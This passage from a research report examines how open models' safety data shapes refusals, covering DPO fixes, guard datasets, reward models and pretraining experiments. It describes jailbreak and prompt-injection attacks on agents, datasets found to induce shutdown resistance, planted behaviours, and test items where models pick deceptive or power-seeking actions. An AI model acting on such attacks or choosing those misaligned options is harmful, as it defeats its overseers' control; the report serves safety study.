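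Reward shaping lowered harmful responses the most in every model, because removing pairs can only stop a model from learning from them, whereas reward shaping can also make it learn more from the good pairs than ordinary DPO would. Neither fix reduced general ability much. On a set of reasoning and mathematics tests, Olmo 3 7B averaged 54.1 before DPO, 62.9 after ordinary DPO, 63.3 with pairs removed and 64.0 with reward shaping.

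After reward shaping, however, three of the four models answered fewer harmless prompts than they had before DPO, and Olmo 3 7B refused nearly a fifth of them. Removing pairs seems better for many uses. On all four models, the harmful response rate was no higher than before DPO, and the model answered more harmless prompts. A developer can also choose a milder $\lambda$ for reward shaping. The 32B model used −2 instead of −5 and still answered 96.4% of harmless prompts.

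For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings, chosen using the same kind of tests, so their results may look slightly better than they should. The 32B and 70B models had only one setting each for these two fixes, and they also improved.

Two other fixes did worse. One was inoculation prompting, which adds to the training prompt an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. The hope is that the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and drop it when the instruction is removed. Bhalla and colleagues couldn't get consistent safety improvements from it.

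Activation steering adds a direction to the model's activations during training. The first experiment pushed the model away from refusal while training it on chosen responses that refuse, so that it would have to learn refusal more strongly to compensate. On Tülu 3 70B, this lowered harmful responses only from 19.7% to 17.9%. It also made the refusal direction less effective at controlling the model, which suggests that the model partly learned to work around the push. Applying the push to rejected responses lowered the rate to 8.8%.

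### Behaviours that resisted correction

The same kinds of fix had much less effect on the odd behaviours. After removal of the relevant cluster of pairs, the model could still identify 28% of benchmark sources, slightly more than after ordinary DPO. Reward shaping reduced the figure only to 23%. Removing pairs with links in the chosen response lowered the number of links from 412 to 354, still far above the original 37. The best fix made a statistically significant difference only for links.

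In the fan fiction case, removing the flagged preference pairs had almost no effect. Bhalla and colleagues then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data. DPO was strengthening a tendency the model already had, and other pairs about fiction could strengthen it too. An auditor with only the preference data could not have found the SFT cluster.

Related behaviours are also hard to separate. When the researchers tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, the model often used fewer emoji and tables as well. Reducing flattery about physics poses a similar problem, because the model still needs to stay polite and agree with users who are right.

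The fixes work better on behaviours that researchers plant deliberately. In one experiment, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote about 5% of the responses in the SFT and preference data to mention goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers on one set of tests. All four kinds of fix reduced this substantially. But the researchers knew what they had planted and built their detector from examples of it, so the result supports the fixes more than the search.

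### Working backwards from the behaviour

An auditor can start from a known bad behaviour and look for the training examples behind it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) did this for OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, adding a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words" to a harmful request made that model comply with requests it had previously refused.

The researchers collected 150 prompts that the model answered differently before and after DPO. For each prompt, they fed both answers to the pre-DPO model and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They averaged these differences to get a direction for the unwanted change. They then compared this direction with the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses in each of 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions matched.

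Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut the harmful behaviour by 63% without worsening the model's results on XSTest. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78% but slightly reduced mathematics performance. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and removing the data from the worst four cut the behaviour by 84%. Developers could filter the data by model in this way without judging individual pairs.

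Goodfire suggests that the top-ranked pairs are mislabelled, but some are debatable. One prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the chosen response provides it. Many people would call a refusal excessive. Yet training on such pairs seems to make a model more willing to write false information about a competitor, so a label that is defensible for one prompt can still worsen the model's responses to others.

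Another approach uses gradients. A gradient describes how training on an example would push each of a model's weights. If a training example pushes the weights in the direction that makes a particular answer more likely, it has probably contributed to that answer. The usual formula for this influence is:

$$\mathcal{I}=g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_{\text{train}}$$

Here $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ are the gradients for the answer in question and for the training example, and $H$ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The score approximates the effect of giving the training example slightly more weight. It doesn't depend on shared wording, so it can rank an unsafe example highly even when a search for similar text would miss it.

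Gradient size is the obstacle, since each gradient has one number for every model weight. Existing methods compress gradients but still need to store and load a large table for every training example. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) instead stores two thin strips of numbers whose product approximates that table. For example, two strips of 100 numbers can replace a 100 by 100 table with 10,000 entries. The method used up to 20 times less storage than LoGRA, an earlier method, at similar or better quality. Li and colleagues ran it on models including Olmo 3 7B and a 70B model with 3.8 million SFT examples.

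In the OLMo 2 study, a gradient method did better than the activation method when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. The gradient method cost about $320 in computing, compared with about $30 for the activation method.

A behaviour may also not come from a small set of examples. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested this possibility on a small-scale imitation of Olmo 3's SFT stage. They trained a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples from the Think data. For each of seven behaviours, they ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

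For most of the behaviours, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combine the word "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't stop the model from telling people that their feelings were valid. Removing bold formatting from every example didn't make the model use less of it. Most of the behaviours appeared even after training on programming problems alone.

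Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo had already learned these habits in midtraining, and that SFT only brings them out. Refusal was the main exception. Training on programming problems didn't increase it, removing the top-ranked examples reduced it, and adding examples back restored it. Their small model gave usable answers only about half the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's finished version, so the results for the full recipe could differ. Still, their results agree with Goodfire's finding that changing the data can alter how often a model refuses much more easily than most other habits.

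### What each step required

Ai2 presents Goodfire's audit as an example of what fully open releases allow. It quotes Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, as saying they "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Different steps of the audit needed different parts of the release, and some would have worked on any model with open weights.

| Step | What an outsider needs |
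|---|---|
| Measure harmful compliance and over-refusal | Final weights and a set of tests |
| Train an SAE or find a refusal direction | Weights, plus ordinary text and prompts |
| Show that a behaviour changed during DPO | Checkpoints from before and after DPO |
| Predict which behaviours DPO will change | Preference pairs and the checkpoint from before DPO |
| Link a behaviour to particular pairs | Preference pairs and at least one checkpoint |
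| Test whether changing the pairs changes the behaviour | All of the above, plus training code and settings |

An outsider with only the final weights could still have counted the invented links or asked for a story about dying fish, but only if they had thought to try it. They also couldn't have learned from the weights that the chosen responses contain links, or that more of the fish stories are in the SFT data.

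For the Olmo models, Bhalla and colleagues started from Ai2's SFT checkpoints and reran DPO with and without their fixes. They could compare each fix with their own baseline only because Ai2 had released the preference pairs and the recipe.

### When the data looks harmless

Most of the problems in Dolci are visible once someone points to the right pairs. But other datasets can change a model's behaviour without containing any example of the new behaviour. For instance, researchers have found that training a model on outdated bird names can make it respond as though it lived in the 19th century.

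In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) studied how predictable the effects of such datasets are. They searched automatically for small SFT datasets that look like normal training data but produce one of eight target behaviours, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown, that a reader would struggle to predict from the data. The search produced 6,575 datasets. The researchers tuned them on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but many had the same effect on larger models and models from other families.

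For each of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers tried to predict a behaviour that the dataset would produce. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, although larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones.

Goodfire's R² of 0.9 is consistent with this. Its search measures visible differences between chosen and rejected responses and predicts that the trained model will show the same differences on similar prompts, while Ye and colleagues study effects on unrelated prompts. A search like Goodfire's that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe to train on, although any problem it does find gives a developer good reason to look closer.

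The 63% figure probably understates how well people could predict the effects of ordinary data, because the collection comes from a search for datasets whose effects are hard to predict. Each dataset has only about 150 examples, and the model trains on nothing else. In a mixture like Dolci, a set that small would be mixed with hundreds of thousands of other examples, which might weaken its effect or hide it from an auditor.

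## NVIDIA's safety datasets and the Nemotron 3 recipe

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranks well above Ai2's open models on Arena, so its recipe may be a better guide to how stronger assistants learn to refuse. NVIDIA publishes separate data for training guard models and for training assistants. It later used prompts from the guard data to teach its assistants when to refuse, so a mislabelled prompt can affect both the guard models and the assistants.

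### Aegis 1.0 and its label for doubtful cases

NVIDIA's first guard dataset, Aegis, reuses prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (*AEGIS*, 2024) kept only the prompts and had a Mistral model write new responses, which avoided the confused replies that make up much of HH-RLHF's harmlessness subset.

Twelve annotators labelled 26,541 items, some single prompts and some whole conversations. Each item got at least three labels, and the annotators agreed about 74% of the time. The labels unevenly cover 13 main kinds of harm. Criminal planning has 2,979 items, but suicide and self-harm has 190, threats 91, and sexual content involving minors 66, so a guard model trained on this data gets very few examples of some of the gravest harms.

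Annotators could also mark an item "needs caution" when they weren't sure it was unsafe, and about 13% of items carry this label. Ghosh and colleagues left developers to decide how to treat them. To show the effect of that choice, they trained Meta's Llama Guard twice on 11,000 Aegis items, once counting "needs caution" items as unsafe and once as safe. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

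| Guard model | OpenAI's moderation test | ToxicChat | Aegis test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, no Aegis training | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Doubtful items count as unsafe | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Doubtful items count as safe | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The strict version scores nine points higher than the other version on NVIDIA's own test and nine points lower on OpenAI's. Both were trained on the same text, so the differences come from a single decision about how to label the doubtful cases. A company that has the data can relabel those cases and retrain, while one that downloads only a finished guard model has to accept the developer's decision.

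### Aegis 2.0

The annotators had labelled each conversation as a whole, which makes the labels unsuitable for training a guard model to judge responses. If someone asks how to send a bomb by post and the assistant refuses, the conversation is labelled unsafe because of the question. A guard model trained on that label learns to classify the refusal as unsafe.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) kept the human label for the prompt and added a separate one for the response. Where people had labeled a conversation unsafe, three language models voted on whether the response itself was harmful. In a version of the guard model trained without some of the other improvements, removing the vote lowered the F1 score for judging responses from 0.753 to 0.511 on Ai2's WildGuard test and from 0.789 to 0.521 on XSTest.

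The researchers chose the three voting models and their instructions by how closely the models' labels matched WildGuard's. They ruled out WildGuard itself because of its licence. Aegis 2.0's response labels therefore lean towards Ai2's definition of harm, and the WildGuard test is a less independent check than it appears.

Aegis 2.0 has 34,248 items, of which 16,880 are prompts alone and 17,368 are prompts with a response. It combines prompts from HH-RLHF with jailbreaks and other adversarial prompts. Mistral 7B complied with many of the harmful requests, so the researchers had Google's Gemma 2 27B write 5,200 refusals. They told it to vary the refusals, for instance by explaining the possible consequences or offering a different kind of help.

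The taxonomy has 12 core categories of harm and nine finer ones. When no category fitted, annotators chose "other" and could describe the harm in their own words. The researchers later sorted these descriptions into the finer categories, such as malware, fraud and unauthorised advice. Including the finer categories in the guard model's instructions raised its average F1 from 0.787 to 0.803.

The table compares the finished guard model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, with two others.

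| Test | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard | Aegis 2.0 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, prompts | 0.788 | 0.721 | 0.770 |
| WildGuard test, prompts | 0.768 | 0.889 | 0.821 |
| WildGuard test, responses | 0.700 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| XSTest, responses | 0.904 | 0.947 | 0.883 |
| Aegis 2.0 test, prompts | 0.773 | 0.819 | 0.868 |
| Aegis 2.0 test, responses | 0.657 | 0.835 | 0.866 |

The Aegis model scores highest on the Aegis test, and WildGuard scores highest at judging the prompts in its own test. On OpenAI's test, which neither developer made, the Aegis model beats WildGuard by about five points, but Llama Guard beats them both. Overall, the Aegis model is roughly as good as WildGuard, with less than half as many training examples.

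Ghosh and colleagues call Aegis 2.0 the first dataset for training guard models that is fully suitable for commercial use, which is its main selling point. OpenAI restricts what companies may do with its models' output. By the researchers' count, GPT-4 produced 85% of WildGuardMix's training data, and the Alpaca model that wrote the BeaverTails answers was itself trained on OpenAI output. For Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA's team used prompts whose licences a legal department had checked and responses from models whose terms permit commercial use. They promised to release the dataset under a permissive commercial licence but said they would monitor access.

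The Aegis 2.0 paper reports 86,736 annotations, which is too few for its stated minimum of three per item. Three annotations for each of the 34,248 items would total 102,744, and even without the 5,200 synthetic refusals, the other 29,048 items would need 87,144. The Aegis 1.0 paper gives the same total, so the figure probably describes the earlier dataset. The 74% agreement rate is also the same in both papers and may describe the earlier dataset too. Anyone who relies on that rate as a measure of Aegis 2.0's quality should relabel a sample first.

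### Twelve languages and images

Aegis 2.0 is mostly in English. NVIDIA's later Safety Guard Dataset v3 covers 12 languages, with harmful and harmless examples in each. It is the second-largest source of training data for the guard model that Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, which NVIDIA released in August 2026. The model has 4 billion parameters and judges images as well as text. A company can also give it a written policy, such as a ban on tax advice, to apply instead of the standard list of harms.

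The largest component is a new set of images with prompts and responses. Some annotators received suitable images and wrote prompts for them, while others received a prompt and a description and looked for a matching image. NVIDIA expected the second method to be faster, but it was 25–30% slower because matching images were hard to find. One annotator labelled each example, a second person checked the work, and an audit covered a random tenth of the examples. This is cheaper than collecting three labels per item, as Aegis did, but it doesn't record how often annotators would disagree.

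Singh and colleagues compare the model with the best available alternative on each kind of test. On harmful prompts with images, the model averages an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the Gemma model it started from. On English text, it does slightly worse than Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

In other languages, NVIDIA's model averages 0.847 for judging responses and Qwen3Guard averages 0.817, but these averages cover only three tests.

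| Test of responses | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Multilingual Aegis, generic | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Multilingual Aegis, adapted | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Nearly all of the NVIDIA guard model's lead comes from the adapted version of NVIDIA's own Aegis data, and Qwen3Guard is ahead on the only test from elsewhere. The adapted Aegis test also helps NVIDIA's model on prompts, where Singh and colleagues report averages of 0.854 for NVIDIA's model and 0.853 for Qwen3Guard. Without that test, the averages would be about 0.837 and 0.851. NVIDIA's model follows NVIDIA's definition of harm very well in many languages, which is useful to anyone who shares that definition.

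The model can also write out its reasoning before it decides, with mixed results. With reasoning on, F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.83 under a policy for a game developer but fell from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for film production.

Singh and colleagues wanted to release both the weights and the training data so that others could reproduce their work, but they released only part of the data because licences and privacy rules cover some of the rest. Their paper mentions six sources in the final training mixture, but its table of released data lists five. Retraining on the public data would still produce a useful guard model, but if its scores differed from the original model's, the missing data could be the reason.

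### Recordings of an agent under attack

An agent that searches the web and uses tools can encounter harmful instructions that its user never wrote. NVIDIA and the security company Lakera attacked one such agent, NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, and published 10,796 recordings of the runs. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) describe the dataset in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*.

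Each file records one complete run, including the input and output of every step. The security part of the dataset has 2,596 runs without defences and 2,600 with them. The part about harmful content has 2,200 runs without defences and 2,200 with them. The remaining runs are 800 attacks and 400 harmless runs.

With these recordings, a researcher can do more than calculate a success rate. They can find the step where a malicious instruction came in, see whether later steps passed it on, and compare that with runs with an active defence. The dataset is much weaker on over-refusal, because only 400 runs are harmless and all of them use the same agent. A defence that wrongly blocked 1% of ordinary work would block about four of these runs.

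### Supervised finetuning in Nemotron 3 Nano

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its smallest Nemotron 3 model, explains how NVIDIA trains an assistant for safety. The harmful prompts come from four existing datasets. Aegis 2.0 (now called Nemotron Content Safety v2) and a synthetic dataset from the company Gretel supply harmful requests, while Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K supply jailbreaks. Aegis 2.0 also supplies harmless prompts for balance.

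To get good refusals, NVIDIA put a "safe prompt wrapper" around each harmful prompt, which is extra text that steers the model writing the response. Different wrappers produce different styles of refusal. For example, the wrapper for a prompt about self-harm encourages the model to mention suicide prevention helplines. The training example presumably pairs the response with the original prompt, because the finished assistant has to respond well without a wrapper.

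A safety classifier then removed unsafe responses, but it doesn't catch needless refusals, because those are safe. If Aegis 2.0 wrongly labels a harmless prompt as harmful, the wrapper will produce a polite refusal, the classifier will pass it, and the assistant will learn to refuse that kind of question.

### How the reward model learned to judge refusals

After SFT, NVIDIA trained Nano with RLVR, then with reinforcement learning from a reward model, and then with RLVR again. The RLVR tasks cover mathematics, programming, science questions, instruction-following, long documents and tool use. None is for safety, so safety training during reinforcement learning has to come from the reward model.

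NVIDIA built the reward model from Qwen3 235B, a large open-weight model. It reads two responses, reasons about them, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and says which is better on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it with this reward:

$$R=-10\,I-|\hat h_1-h_1|-|\hat h_2-h_2|-|\hat r-r|$$

The values $h_1$, $h_2$ and $r$ are the correct helpfulness scores and ranking from the training data, and the versions with hats are the model's predictions of them. $I$ is 1 if the output is in the wrong format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first response refuses a request for help making a bomb and the second complies, so the correct scores are 5 and 1 and the correct ranking is 1. If the model predicts scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 2, it earns $-1-2-1=-4$, compared with 0 for a perfect prediction.

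The training data includes safety preference pairs. For a harmful prompt, the chosen response is a refusal written like the SFT refusals, and the rejected one is an unsafe answer. NVIDIA got the unsafe answers by jailbreaking models or asking them directly and keeping the harmful output. For a harmless prompt, the chosen response is an ordinary answer, and the rejected one is a refusal from a model told to refuse. For each prompt, five open models wrote responses, and NVIDIA randomly picked one pair from those that passed its filters.

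This method avoids the problem with Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs, because the label depends on whether the response is safe and whether it needlessly refuses, not on which model wrote it. But refusals generated from templates may sound alike, so a reward model could learn to recognise the template and still miss a vague half-answer that is just as unhelpful.

Another part of the reward could encourage refusals by accident. Nano writes 16 responses to each prompt, and NVIDIA adjusts their scores to stop the model from rambling. The response with the shortest reasoning gains half a point over the one with the longest, and the same goes for the length of the answer. (The shortest can gain up to another point if it also scores in the top fifth of the group.)

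Refusals are usually short. For a harmless question that sounds dangerous, the reward model might score a full answer at 4 and a refusal at 3.2. If the refusal has the shortest reasoning and answer in the group and the full answer has the longest of both, the refusal gains one point relative to the full answer and wins by 0.2. A reward model that scored needless refusals at 1 or 2 would prevent this. NVIDIA released the reward model, so anyone with enough hardware can test it on borderline questions and check whether it scores full answers far enough above refusals.

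### Response policies in Nemotron 3 Super

Nano's wrappers use different kinds of refusal for different kinds of harm. For Nemotron 3 Super, which has about 120 billion parameters, NVIDIA made choosing the response type a separate step. A classifier assigns one of a fixed set of response types based on the prompt's labels, its harm category and the output of several small detectors. The detectors check for things like a risk of self-harm or instructions hidden in a document.

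A model should offer supportive resources to someone in despair, and refuse a request for a pipe bomb with a brief reason. If a user asks it to summarise an email that contains the line "send me this person's passwords", it should summarise the email and ignore that line. Training only on refusals would give the model no example of this last response.

A language model then writes a short reasoning trace about why the prompt might be unsafe and what limits a response should respect. It writes the final answer from that trace, and a moderation classifier filters the result. This gives the developer more control than Ai2 had over the traces that DeepSeek R1 wrote for Olmo 3 Think. However, an error by the classifier affects both the reasoning and the answer, so the two will agree and look convincing.

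NVIDIA kept Nano's four sources of harmful prompts and added synthetic prompts that test for over-refusal, demographic bias and copying of copyrighted text. It also added two safety tasks to RLVR. One rewards the model for not refusing harmless prompts that touch on safety, and the other rewards it for resisting jailbreaks. For the jailbreak task, NVIDIA used PAIR, an automated attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until the target model complies.

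These attacks targeted an early version of Super that had been through SFT only. The prompts therefore exploit that version's weaknesses, and reinforcement learning may have removed some and created others. Attacking the latest model before each round, as Peking University did for Safe RLHF, takes more work but finds new weaknesses as they appear.

Super's SFT has two stages. The first gives every token equal weight and the second gives every conversation equal weight, the same difference that caused Ai2 trouble with Tülu 3's software. If $\ell_{c,t}$ is the error on token $t$ of conversation $c$, $n_c$ is the number of tokens in that conversation's responses, and $N$ is the number of conversations, the two losses are:

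$$\mathcal{L}_1=\frac{\sum_c\sum_t \ell_{c,t}}{\sum_c n_c},\qquad \mathcal{L}_2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_t \ell_{c,t}$$

In a batch with a 100-token refusal and a 9,900-token mathematics solution, the refusal has 1% of the weight in the first stage and 50% in the second. NVIDIA added the second stage because the first made the model worse at giving short answers to long inputs. Rerunning the recipe without the second stage could produce a model that refuses less reliably.

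### Ultra and the 3.5 models

NVIDIA describes Ultra's post-training as "substantially redesigned" from Super's. It keeps the two stages of SFT, relies less on successive rounds of reinforcement learning, and adds distillation from several teacher models.

With this method, Ultra's refusals depend partly on its teachers. If a teacher that specialises in programming complies too readily with requests for harmful code, Ultra can learn to do the same, even if its safety data is excellent. NVIDIA lists four checkpoints for Ultra: the base model, the finished model, a compressed version of it and the reward model. The teachers aren't on the list, so an outsider who finds this behaviour in Ultra can't test whether a teacher had it first. Findings about Super's refusals also may not apply to Ultra.

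In August, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard Deliver Faster, Smarter, More Efficient* (Briski, 2026) introduced a 30-billion-parameter successor to Nano. In October, NVIDIA (2026) introduced Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which also accepts images. Images give attackers another way to disguise a request, so the text-only safety data for Nano and Super wouldn't be enough for that model.

Nemotron-Cascade 2, another of NVIDIA's open models, reuses 4,000 safety examples from earlier Nemotron work. This reuse makes an audit of the examples more valuable, because a flaw in them could affect every model that uses them. Ai2's WildJailbreak experiments suggest that even a few thousand safety examples can make a large difference in how a model handles direct requests.

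### What a rerun would be missing

According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA provides the recipe, the code and "most of the data" used to train the model. Because some of the data isn't released, training on the downloads can't exactly repeat the original run.

| Ingredient | What NVIDIA's report on Nano provides |
|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts | Names of the four source datasets |
| SFT responses | A public collection of SFT data, with no list of the safety examples in it |
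| Wrappers and refusal templates | A description of what they do |
| Safety classifier used as a filter | A mention, without a name |
| Safety preference pairs | A description of how NVIDIA made them |
| Reward model | Weights |
| Model after SFT | Not among the released checkpoints |

Anyone can start checking the source datasets for mislabelled prompts today. Recreating the responses from the description would require writing new wrappers and choosing another classifier, and would produce different refusals. The proportions of the training mixture are also hard to recover. NVIDIA trained on more than 18 million examples and repeated small datasets many times, so the size of a safety dataset doesn't show how much weight it had. The published chart of the mixture leaves out anything below 1%.

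According to an appendix to the report, NVIDIA began post-training from an earlier base model than the one it released. The company had found weaknesses in the earlier model and trained a better one for publication. The released model scores 78.05 on the HumanEval programming test, against 69.51 for the earlier one. A researcher who follows every step from the public base model will therefore end up with a different assistant.

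Even the released data can differ from what the model was trained on. After Nano's pretraining had begun, NVIDIA noticed that its filters had let uninformative translated web pages into one dataset, and it removed about 10.6% of that dataset's text before publishing it. The public copy is therefore better for training a new model.

### No safety scores by stage

*Nemotron 3 Nano* reports no safety scores for the finished model or any stage of training, and no experiment in which NVIDIA removed the safety data. Its results cover knowledge, reasoning, tool use, conversation, long documents and languages. The main results for Super cover the same areas and also omit safety, although Super was trained on two reinforcement learning tasks devoted to safety.

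The gap matters most for Nano's final stage, which was RLVR without any safety tasks. Nano may have lost some of its safety training during that stage, as Tülu 3's two smaller models seem to have done, but nobody outside NVIDIA can tell without the checkpoint from before it.

NVIDIA did run a before-and-after test of this kind for another problem, Nano's occasional attempts to use tools it didn't have. After 50 steps of DPO, the rate of these attempts on a set of hard science questions fell from 8.33% to 0.7%. NVIDIA left DPO out of the final recipe because reinforcement learning worked about as well. A similar test for refusals would have taken little effort.

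In 2025, NVIDIA released a separate safety recipe for developers who want to make open models safer. The company claims gains of 6% in content safety and 7% in security. These figures are for the recipe as a whole, so they don't show how much any one dataset contributed.

More independent tests are starting to appear. In October 2026, NVIDIA and several partners released Model Risk Bench, a public set of tests for the risks of using open models in a business. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes new tests for risks that previously had no public test. Each test pairs a request the model should decline with a similar one it should carry out.

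Scale tested Nemotron, gave it further safety training and tested it again. Scale says each round of training needed little computing power and the models kept their general abilities. It sells this kind of training, so it has a reason to present the results favorably. The experiment starts from a finished Nemotron model, so it measures what extra training adds to NVIDIA's safety data. The effect of NVIDIA's data itself is still unknown.

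## Experiments that retrain models with parts of the recipe changed

Several research groups have changed one part of Ai2's Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 recipe and retrained the model. They altered the pretraining text, replaced the safety examples, or removed a fifth of the SFT data. Ai2's releases make these experiments possible, but NVIDIA hasn't released enough of the Nemotron 3 recipe for outsiders to retrain that model without its safety data.

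### Changing the pretraining text about AI

The web is full of stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this text makes models behave worse. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, in four versions:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text.
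- **Filtered:** the same text without documents that matched a blocklist of AI terms, about 9% of the pretraining data.
- **Extra misaligned:** ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI system takes the harmful option.
- **Extra aligned:** ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI system considers the harmful option and rejects it.

The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from AI safety texts. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misalignment rate is how often a model picks the bad action, averaged over four wordings and both orders of the actions, because small models tend to favour whichever comes first.

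The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which come from textbooks, so those questions test whether the effect spreads to new situations.

All four models then went through SFT on Ai2's Instruct mixture of 2.15 million examples and DPO on Ai2's preference pairs. The table gives misalignment rates from prompts that tell the model it is an AI.

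| Pretraining text | Main questions, before post-training | Main questions, after | Textbook questions, before | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Extra misaligned | 50.8% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Extra aligned | 9.2% | 12.4% | 5.9% | 9.6% |

Every model received the same post-training, so the 29-point gap between the unfiltered and extra-aligned models must come from pretraining or chance differences between runs. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data barely changed the unfiltered model. The size of that change depends on the prompt, though. When the prompt didn't mention AI, the unfiltered model's rate after post-training was 34.9%.

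The extra-misaligned model is the odd case, because it started as the worst of the four but finished with a much lower rate than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour gives post-training a clearer target. But when they added the misaligned documents only in midtraining, the rate after post-training was 46.8%, worse than the unfiltered model's. Repeated runs would show whether the timing matters that much. They would also help with a smaller problem, which is that the unfiltered model reused a pretraining checkpoint from an earlier project, while the models with extra documents saw their data in a different order.

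Post-training made the extra-aligned model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Ai2's safety examples, which deal with people misusing a model, and the test, which deals with a model that deceives or seeks power. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because every model received the same safety examples. Repeating SFT on the unfiltered and extra-aligned models without those examples would test this directly and take much less compute than new pretraining.

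The researchers left out reinforcement learning to keep the experiment simple. Latif and colleagues tested Olmo 3's checkpoints and found that this stage can change safety considerably, so including it might narrow or widen the gap between the four models. The researchers also limited DPO examples to 2,048 tokens instead of Ai2's 8,192, which left 13% of the responses incomplete.

Anyone repeating the work will also need the code to determine what data the models were trained on, because the reported dataset sizes conflict. Tice and colleagues give the number of preference pairs as 150,000 in one place and 270,000 in another, and they reprint Ai2's table, which lists 259,922. They mention 150,000 safety examples in the SFT data, but the rows in that table add up to about 110,000.

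In one follow-up experiment, further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code left the misalignment rates roughly unchanged. In another, finetuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips made all the models start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the extra-aligned model had no consistent advantage. That model also scored lower on seven general tests, averaging 45% against 49% for the unfiltered model.

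Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so a well-funded university group could afford to retrain one with a single ingredient of pretraining changed. Training each of the four versions three times would cost about $420,000.

### When to add the text

Tice and colleagues also found that, after post-training, adding aligned documents in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested timing more strictly in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) and got a different result for some behaviours.

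A language model, guided by a written list of values, wrote short first-person comments on about a tenth of the documents in 500 billion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in midtraining. Both models were trained on exactly the same tokens, so a difference between them can't be due to one having more training text.

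The early comments made the model follow the listed values more closely and choose better actions in moral dilemmas it hadn't trained on. The late comments had little effect on either, but they protected against jailbreaks at least as well as the early ones. On the dilemmas, early comments outperformed late ones by about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and by 19 points for the larger model.

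The two studies' results may differ because their tests do. The synthetic documents in *Alignment Pretraining* discuss the same situations as its main test questions, and a model could learn this material late in training. Learning to apply general values to unfamiliar dilemmas probably takes longer.

Minder and colleagues also changed the post-training answers. Their standard SFT data has 300,000 prompts, 90% from WildChat and 10% from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, with new answers that express the same values as the pretraining comments. The comments helped less when the SFT data kept the source datasets' original answers. Developers who change only the pretraining text may therefore lose part of the gain if they reuse someone else's SFT data unaltered, as Tice and colleagues did.

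### Replacing the safety examples in Dolci

Most of the safety examples in Dolci are in English. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) replaced many of them with examples in 44 languages. They used a language model to replace the harmful words in harmful WildGuardMix prompts with labelled blanks. For example, "Where can I buy heroin in Leeds?" might become "Where can I buy [illegal substance] in [city]?" The template is harmless, so a model that would refuse to translate the original will translate it. The researchers then filled the blanks with harmful terms, with local people and places, or with something innocent such as rye flour. Each harmful prompt therefore has a harmless counterpart with almost the same wording.

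To make room for new data, the researchers deleted every Dolci row that came from WildGuardMix and every reply that opened with a refusal. The second filter would also have removed most of WildJailbreak's refusals but kept its helpful answers to harmless prompts. The final mixture has 1.85 million rows from Dolci and about 409,000 new ones, split almost evenly between harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with answers.

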